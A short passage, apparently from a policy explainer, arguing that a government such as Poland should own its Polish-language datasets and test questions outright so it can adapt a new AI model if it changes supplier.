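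If Poland changed supplier, it could not transfer its fine-tuned weights to a model with a different design, but it could adapt the new model with the same Polish texts, test questions and trained engineers. A government that fears losing its supplier should therefore own its datasets and tests outright, under licences that let it use them with any model.
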